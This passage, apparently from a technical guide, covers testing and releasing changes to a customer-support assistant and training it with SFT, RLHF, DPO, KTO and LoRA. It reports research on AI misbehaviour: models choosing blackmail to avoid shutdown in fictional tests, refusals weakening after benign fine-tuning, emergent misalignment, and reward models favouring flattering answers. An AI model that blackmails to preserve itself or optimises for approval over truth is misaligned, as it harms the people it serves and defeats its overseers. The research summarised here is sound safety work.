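2. check that past failures have not returned;
3. have people compare old and new answers without knowing which is which;
4. release the new version to a few users;
5. run an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random;
6. keep the old version ready throughout.

### Replaying requests and past failures

In a replay, the new version answers real requests, but no customer sees its answers. Airbnb did this before replacing the single model in its support assistant with two, one that decides what to do and a smaller one that writes the reply. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems on about 1,000 turns. References to unavailable support actions fell from 2.1% to zero, but the score for style and tone also fell, from 76 to 69.

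GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* advises changing one major thing at a time, such as the prompt or the model, and repeating the test after each change.

When a company replays a conversation to test a change, the assistant's tools must not repeat real actions, such as issuing a refund. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that runs new code at chosen steps and supplies recorded results for the others. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, its tests flagged every unrepaired failure and accepted the repairs. But if the new prompt makes the assistant look up a different customer, no recorded result exists, so the company needs a test copy of its database.

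A replay also can't show how a user would have responded to the new answer, because the next message in the log responds to the old one. It can also be inaccurate if it leaves out what the application remembers about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that models gave meaningfully different results when tested through users' own personalised accounts. The company should save each customer's notes with the request and include them in the replay.

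Past failures should have their own fixed set of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set whenever the model, prompt, search ranking or document collection changes, and checking for broken rules rather than changed wording. The export test, for example, would pass any answer that names only existing menus. Each test should run several times, as when looking for a failure's cause, because a single run can miss an occasional fault.

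### Comparing answers blind

In a blind comparison, a specialist sees a request with the old and new versions' answers, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one or declares a tie. If specialists prefer the new version in 60% of the pairs that aren't ties, about 200 such pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Specialists should also grade each answer against the rubric, since the better answer may still be unacceptable.

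The version that an LLM judge prefers can do worse with real customers. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested several trained versions of a support assistant at the company T-Tech in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. An LLM judge preferred a version trained partly to match standard answers from human operators over the final version in 74% of the pairs that were not ties. In a nine-day live test, the version the judge preferred closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the final version closed 84.4%.

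*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compares an automatic score with live experiments on how much people used an assistant. In 113 comparisons, the raw score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times. After the researchers adjusted it with a formula fixed before those experiments, it made no such errors. They still use the score only to choose what to test, and experiments to decide what to release.

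Results at the bank Nubank were more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions with fewer failures before release generally had more satisfied customers afterwards. The best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points below the first version's. With a smaller gap, such as between two good versions, it is probably harder to predict which will satisfy customers more.

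Some companies hope to test changes on simulated users instead of live ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) argues that a test on language models' responses is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify where such tests would be most useful.

### A small release and a way back

Engineers call a limited first release a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point. This protects users but hides the fault unless the dashboard shows the two versions separately. Google also warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing the weeks before and after, since users' behaviour changes over time.

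Five per cent of the support assistant's traffic is about 83 conversations a day. At that volume, a fault that affects one conversation in five would show up within hours, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only a 44% chance of appearing in a week, so the company should keep watching for faults as it expands the release. Nubank starts new versions at 1% of traffic, but that would give the invoicing company only 17 conversations a day.

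The company should be able to return to the previous version by changing a setting. It therefore has to keep the old prompt, articles, search index and tool descriptions together, along with the old checkpoint if it trained the model. Airbnb kept its previous system available while moving to the new one and logged each part separately, so staff could reverse only the part that failed.

Reverting to the old version doesn't remove any wrong notes the new version saved to the assistant's memory, and the old version will read them. If the company labels each note with the version that wrote it, it can remove the bad ones after reverting and, during the test, keep one version's notes from influencing the other.

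### How many conversations an A/B test needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates that the company expects from the old and new versions, each version needs about

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Setting z_{α/2} to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. Setting z_β to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. The first factor is then about 7.85.

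The support assistant receives down-votes in 0.5% of conversations. If the number of dissatisfied users falls by a fifth and they vote as often as before, this drops to 0.4%. Detecting the drop takes

n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.003984) / 0.001² ≈ 70,000

conversations per version. For the matching fall in graded failures, from 10% to 8%, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

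The next table adds the LLM judge from the earlier example, which passes 90% of acceptable answers and fails 70% of unacceptable ones.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Conversations per version | What the test takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-votes | 0.5% | 0.4% | 70,000 | Nearly three months of all traffic |
| Specialists' grades | 10% | 8% | 3,200 | 640 hours of grading |
| LLM judge's failures | 16% | 14.8% | 14,200 | 17 days of all traffic |

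All three rows describe the same improvement. The judge is the most practical choice for a small company, as long as specialists grade a sample of each version's answers to check the judge's error rates.

The company should set the length of the test in advance. If it checks the result ten times at even intervals and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

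### Using the same requests for both versions

A replay usually needs fewer requests because both versions answer the same ones. Suppose the new version fixes 4% of answers and breaks 2%. The failure rate again falls from 10% to 8%, but the other 94% of requests give the same result with both versions and add very little noise. If f is the share of answers fixed and b the share broken, the number of requests is

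n = 7.85 × [ f + b − (f − b)² ] / (f − b)² = 7.85 × 0.0596 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,170.

Specialists would grade 2,340 answers instead of 6,400. The reduction depends on the two versions failing on many of the same requests. If their failures were unrelated, the new version would fix 9.2% of answers and break 7.2%, and the formula would give 3,200 again.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that testing both models on the same questions typically halves the variance of the difference between their scores, and so halves the number of questions needed. Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the variance further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference falls from 11 points with separate questions to 8 with shared ones, and to between 2 and 4 when answers are also averaged.

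An A/B test can't use this method, since each live conversation involves only one version.

### Several conversations from one user

The A/B formula assumes that conversations are independent, but those from the same user are not. Someone who never votes won't vote in any of them, and someone with unusual tax settings may get a bad answer every time. If each user has m conversations and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the company must multiply its sample size by the design effect,

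1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three conversations per user and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. The 3,200 conversations per version become about 4,500, and the 70,000 for the down-vote test become 98,000, which would extend that test to nearly four months. A longer test also collects more conversations from the same people, and each additional one adds less information. At this correlation, one user's conversations can never provide more information than five independent conversations.

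The correction can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on the same problem in different languages.

The company should assign each user to one version for the whole test and calculate the uncertainty by user. It should probably give everyone at a customer firm the same version, because colleagues share settings and talk to one another. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) instead assigned each conversation separately, so the same person could use several versions of a coding assistant. This can make a comparison more precise because each person's habits affect the results for both versions, but it can't show whether one version makes people stop using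 the product.

Before the test, the company can check that the two groups had similar traffic and similar rates of transfer to staff, as *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) did. It can also compare the old version with itself, a check used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If these comparisons of identical versions show a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, the error estimates are too small.

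### Measures that can block a release

Users may rate an assistant highly even if it promises refunds it can't give. Before the test, the company should therefore set limits on serious errors such as wrong tax advice, leaks of other customers' data, and unauthorised promises or actions. It should not release a version that breaks any of these limits, however good the ratings. It should also be able to stop a release because of slow replies, high costs, worse results in one language or difficulty reaching a person.

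GitHub applied this principle to a tool that looks for passwords and keys left in code. GitHub wanted to reduce false alarms, but a version could advance only if it still found enough of the real secrets. At Airbnb, one development version passed its checks for correctness and support from sources but failed a separate risk check, so the company did not expand its release.

T-Tech required critical errors to stay below 5% of reviewed conversations. Assessors who did not know which version they were reviewing found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments, and the upper limit of the interval was 1.6%. A 5% ceiling would allow the invoicing company 2,500 conversations with critical errors a month, so it should choose a much lower one. It should also compare the ceiling with the upper limit rather than the estimate, because a small test can easily produce a low estimate by luck.

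For the same reason, finding no significant increase in harm doesn't show that a version is safe. In Airbnb's replay, 7.6% of the old system's responses and 8.4% of the new one's raised a risk flag about cancellations or refunds. The difference was not significant, but Zhao and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the risks are equal.

Some measures need to be checked against a second one. An assistant can close a conversation without solving the problem, so T-Tech also counted customers who came back within 48 hours. In its final A/B test, the share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8% while repeat contacts fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that many of the extra closures solved the customer's problem. Gupta and colleagues point out that a team can raise satisfaction with its assistant by passing difficult cases to staff, so it should track both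 satisfaction and the share of problems solved without staff.

According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, the company's teams reverse about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary measures such as crash rates and retention. No offline test had flagged the problems that led to these reversals. But if too many measures could block a release, false alarms would stop good releases. With twelve independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

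### Effects that take longer than the test

T-Tech's final A/B test lasted eight days, and Meta's experiments measured results after seven. A customer who receives wrong tax advice may not discover the error until the end of the quarter, after a test of that length has ended. Another may come to depend on the assistant and never learn the invoicing program. At first this looks like success, because the customer uses the assistant more and rates it well.

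Following users for longer helps measure a change's effect. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a one-week test of a shopping assistant that tracked returning users for another seven days. The new version raised the return rate by 1.15 percentage points during the test week and by 1.61 with the extra days included. Two weeks is still too short to detect dependence, and return rates can be hard to interpret. A shopper may return because they like the assistant, but a customer may return to a support assistant because they still have the original problem.

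To look for slow effects, the invoicing company could keep a random 5% of customers on the old version for six months and compare renewals, repeat contacts and requests for a human. It should count everyone assigned to each version, including those who stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, the figures will omit people who lost trust and left, and the ratings of those who remain may even improve. The comparison will end early if the provider retires the model that the old version uses.

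## Training the model on human feedback

Suppose the invoicing company moves its assistant to an open-weight model so that it can change the weights. The company has answers that support specialists have corrected, pairs of answers in which someone preferred one, and votes on individual answers. Different training methods use these three kinds of data.

### Imitating corrected answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that people wrote or corrected. For a request x and a target answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

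L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the request and the earlier tokens. Training lowers the loss by making the target tokens more probable. If the right next word is "Reports" and the model gives it a probability of 5%, that word adds 3.0 to the loss. At 50% it would add only 0.7.

Supervised fine-tuning gives every token in the corrected reply equal weight. If a specialist corrects one menu name in an 80-word reply, the model trains on all 80 words, including any clumsy ones the specialist left alone. The method also uses only the corrected reply, so the model gets no information about what was wrong with the original.

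The loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on a set of written answers for 16 passes. The loss on unseen answers stopped improving after the first pass, but later passes still raised people's ratings of the model's answers. The company should therefore save several checkpoints and have people grade answers from each.

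### Turning preferences into scores

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so RLHF starts from preference pairs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a textbook on the method.

The first step is to train the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a score. They then need a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

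P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

The training loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them.

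A preference pair shows only which answer was better, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. If two answers to the export question both name the old menu and the specialist prefers the shorter one, the reward model may learn to favour short answers, but it won't learn from that pair which menu is correct.

The reward model also can't be much more reliable than the people it learns from. Labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some of these labellers predicted those labellers' preferences with 72% accuracy and other labellers' preferences with 70%.

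### Maximising reward near the original model

The second step trains the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a request, the reward model scores it in place of a human rater, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the model.

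Maximising the score alone would push the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers the new model generates. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

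Suppose only two answers are possible. The original model writes the worse one, with reward 0.5, 80% of the time and the better one, with reward 1.5, 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7. A model that always wrote the better answer would have an average reward of 1.5, but its KL divergence from the original model would be log 5, or about 1.61. With β = 1, its reward minus the KL penalty would be −0.11, lower than the original model's 0.7.

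Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which earlier work had derived:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

In words, the best model takes the original probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the two answers above, the solution depends heavily on β:

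| β | Chance of the better answer |
|---|---|
| No training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The formula also shows how training can achieve more than picking the best of several attempts. If the original model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a good answer, and that answer's reward is 1 point higher than any alternative's, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives it about 96% of the time. Four attempts by the original model would include it only about 0.4% of the time. But an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and reinforcement learning finds a rare answer only if the model happens to write it during training.

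### DPO: training on the pairs directly

RLHF needs a reward model and has to generate new answers throughout training, which makes it slow and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution above, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the difficult part, because computing it would mean adding up every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one, the loss becomes

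L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Every term in this formula is a probability that the two models can compute directly. The model being trained also serves as the reward model, because an answer's implied reward is how much training has raised that answer's probability.

For the support assistant's export complaint, suppose that partway through training the corrected answer is 2.7 times as probable as it was originally, and the answer with the old menu is 37% as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are +1 and −1. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.55, and the loss is about 0.60, down from 0.69 before training, when both logarithms were 0.

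The strength of each update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, here 0.45. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore influence it more than pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

A weakness of the loss is that the margin can stay the same even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. For example, the margin would still be 0.2 if the logarithms were −1 and −3. The company should therefore watch the two probabilities separately during training.

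In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. However, DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, which may differ from what the model now writes. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one. The invoicing company's old pairs came from the model it used to rent, so they may work less well for its new open model.

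### KTO: training on single votes

Applications rarely collect comparisons between pairs of responses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used votes on single responses in its experiments with simulated users, because providers generally receive such votes for free. DPO can't use them directly because it trains on pairs.

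Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky, two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. As in DPO, an answer's implied reward is the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The loss for one vote is

- λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] for an up-voted answer;
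- λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] for a down-voted answer.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved overall. An up-voted answer lowers the loss only by gaining more than z₀. If users liked a short, correct export answer and training made all short answers more probable, z₀ would rise too and the loss would hardly improve. The model therefore has to learn what was particular to the good answer. The software estimates z₀ with little computation by matching each request in a batch with the answer to a different request.

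The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the weighted number of up-votes between 1 and 1.5 times the weighted number of down-votes. If the invoicing company, with 450 up-votes and 250 down-votes, sets λ_D to 1, it should choose a λ_U between 1.2 and 1.8.

KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers. In another test, on Mistral-7B, they kept only one answer per request, which removed 72% of the data and left no pairs. KTO's answers then won 63% of comparisons with a reference answer, against 60% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, so KTO matched DPO with much less information.

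These experiments created votes by splitting existing preference data, so they don't test the bias of real voters. The weights can balance up-votes and down-votes, but they can't supply the opinions of users who never vote. KTO also nearly ignores examples whose implied reward is very high or very low. This protects the model from some mistaken votes but can also make it miss rare, difficult cases.

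### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made RLHF the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. Its starting point, GPT-3, could continue almost any text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful answers, and trained the model in three stages:

| Stage | Requests | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
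| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

Ranking is efficient because four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on their requests. The researchers used at most 200 requests per customer, removed personal information from the training requests and tested the model on requests from different customers.

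Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Other labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

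The training also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in training on the kind of text originally used to train GPT-3 greatly reduced these declines without lowering the labellers' ratings.

### How the leading labs use human feedback now

Human preferences are now one of several training signals. In AI feedback, a language model compares or grades answers, often using principles or a rubric that people wrote. With checkable rewards, software tests the answer, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Human feedback remains useful for qualities such as tone, which no program can test. Lambert writes that no one outside the labs knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

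Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that most of the alignment training for Claude 4, released in 2025, was RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. This had worked for chatbots but transferred poorly to agents. In fictional tests where a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations, but this only reduced misconduct in three such tests from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples to include the reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3%. The company then achieved the same improvement with a much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the assistant gives careful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. For people writing corrected answers, this suggests that explaining the right action can teach a model more than showing the action alone.

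Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents about its constitution, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model, and says that the constitution "plays a crucial role" in training. The training mix may still include user data such as feedback and bug reports, according to Anthropic's (2026) description of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released in September 2026.

AI grading can apply experts' standards to many more answers. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that writes and refines grading rubrics, then uses another model's grades as the training reward. The open model Qwen3.5-9B did better after training on 1,204 health questions with these rubrics than with a competing system's rubrics. The final test used criteria written by experts, but the same AI model graded both the training and test answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers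 that this particular grader scores highly.

### How much data a run needs

Feedback datasets are tiny compared with the text used in a model's original training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. That is over three million times as much text as in Anthropic's dataset of ethical advice.

Research on refusals has found that even 1,600 ordinary examples can change a model's behaviour considerably. Correcting that many answers would take a specialist about 270 hours at ten minutes each. At 700 votes a month, the invoicing company would collect 1,600 votes in a little over two months, but 33,000 would take almost four years. Those 33,000 votes would still contain less information than InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings.

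Preference data is expensive to buy. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and delivering data in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers often discard more of the data from the early batches than from later ones, while they and the supplier are still settling the instructions. A company the size of the invoicing firm would probably do better to train on corrections from its own specialists, and to use KTO to train on the votes it collects.

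### What training can do that a prompt can't

Training can make a model behave a certain way by default, without any instruction. A prompt has to state the rule on every request, and the model may still fail to follow it when the prompt contains eighty others. The difference was once large. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 71% of the time, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Current models follow prompts much better, so the gain from training is likely to be smaller today.

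Training a behaviour into the model can shorten the prompt. At the earlier estimate of $600 a month for 1,000 extra prompt tokens, removing 800 of them would save the company $480 a month. That saving would have to cover the training and any extra cost of running its own model. The company should keep prices, menus and policies out of the training data where possible, because the model would need retraining whenever they changed.

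Training can also give a smaller model a skill that a larger one has. The company could have a strong model answer thousands of support questions, ask specialists to remove or correct the bad answers, and fine-tune a small model on the resulting set. Training can make up for a large difference in size on ordinary requests: people preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model may still fail on unusual questions that the training answers didn't cover.

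Preference training is especially good at shifting many small habits at once, including habits that are hard to describe in a prompt. Lambert compares answers from two versions of the open model Tülu 3 to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version with only supervised fine-tuning wrote four plain paragraphs. The version also trained with DPO gave similar information, but with a numbered list, bold headings and separate lists of applications and challenges. Its answer was also longer, even though the developers had used a form of DPO that controls for length.

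A user who complained, "I didn't need an essay," would probably prefer the earlier version. Preference training fits the model to the average taste of many labellers, so the invoicing company should check which habits its own labellers reward.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, whereas an adapter such as LoRA trains only a small addition. With LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes

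W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A,

where r is the rank, α sets the size of the change, and B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. LoRA relies on the assumption that the change a task requires is much simpler than the model itself.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) warns that a LoRA adapter adds some computation to every answer unless the developer merges it into the original weights. LoRA is also more sensitive than full fine-tuning to its settings, especially the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step.

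An adapter is easy to undo because removing it restores the original model exactly. The company could also keep separate adapters for answering support questions and drafting invoices, and run both on one copy of the model.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, old language model, on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 points with LoRA, but the model learned less with LoRA. After the last task, average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA.

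Other kinds of adapter seem to have no general advantage over LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods in 12 settings, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of them.

Researchers disagree about whether adapters themselves reduce forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons tested each method only at the learning rate that worked best for the new task. Lowering the rate reduces forgetting in full fine-tuning too. The paper's experiments tried many rates with the same optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) as the original training, and always produced a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about equal forgetting with LoRA and full fine-tuning,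 perhaps because the models could already translate well and didn't need to change much.

LoRA therefore looks like a sensible default for a company that can afford only a few training runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old skills. The company should test each checkpoint on both the new behaviour and a fixed set of ordinary requests. If the new model writes better export instructions but makes more mistakes in French, the average support score might not reveal the extra mistakes.

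### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

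How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of seven of the models. Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18, and a set of programming instructions in 15. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions had little effect, except that the mathematics problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

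This is plausibly because general instruction data contain many examples of a model doing what it is told. Support conversations look more like these data than like exam questions, so the invoicing company should expect some risk.

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA on the same three instruction datasets:

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
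|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 41–71% |

After fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate the two using the original models' activity, and the same probes worked almost perfectly on every fine-tuned version when applied at the end of the user's request. Just before the answer began, however, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions. A repair should therefore aim to restore the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

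Training on harmless material can still make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on mathematics problems substantially damaged Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, whereas the same model's refusals had stayed intact after training on the same problems in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The training settings or safety tests may explain the difference. Results also vary between runs with the same model and data, where changing only the random seed changed the share of harmful requests fulfilled by as much as 26 percentage points.

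The company should test refusals on every checkpoint it considers releasing, including requests specific to its business, such as help with forging an invoice. Even a short training run isn't necessarily safe. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, the rate had typically risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points after 25 of 200 training steps.

### Spread to unrelated tasks

A model with weakened refusals complies with more harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes the two problems and notes that emergent misalignment occurs even with rank-1 LoRA adapters, the smallest possible. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, such an adapter adds 8,192 parameters.

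Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it wrote reduced the rate to between 21% and 24%.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 27.7% of a model's judged answers were broadly misaligned after a narrow fine-tune. When the researchers repeated the training while blocking a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity, the rate fell to zero. Blocking the same number of random patterns left it at 27.5%. This suggests that the training strengthened a general pattern already present in the model. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data would cause broad misalignment.

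Training can also improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail in its tests from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which resembled the tests.

Ordinary support data are much less harmful than the data in the misalignment experiments. But if users upvote wrong but confident tax advice, a company that trains on those votes will be rewarding bad advice, and this may also affect the model's answers on other subjects. To check, the company could follow the design in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which compares each model before and after training and includes a matching run on harmless data. The invoicing company would do a second run of the same size on advice that specialists have verified, then ask both versions the same questions about unrelated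 subjects.

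## Three companies that trained on live user feedback

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have all trained models on their users' reactions and described what went wrong. Meta used heart emojis, Cursor used what programmers did with suggested code, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then trained the chatbot to write messages likely to receive them.

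They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest link with people coming back. After adjusting for first-day use of the chatbot, a heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But if the ratio means the share of messages with a heart, ten points is a hundred times the usual rate. Training later raised the rate by at most 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% if the same relationship held. The paper leaves training for retention to future work.

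The reward model learned from a million answers. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised their share of the data to 10%. Collecting that many hearts at the natural rate takes about 100 million messages. When the model compared an answer that had received a heart with one that hadn't, it scored the answer with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the answers it scored highest were warm, encouraging and often goodbyes. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals.

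The reward model worked very well as a test of new versions. Han and colleagues had it score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. But none of these versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result doesn't show how far to trust the score once a model is trained to raise it.

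The researchers next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version generated four answers to a prompt and was trained on the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
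| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
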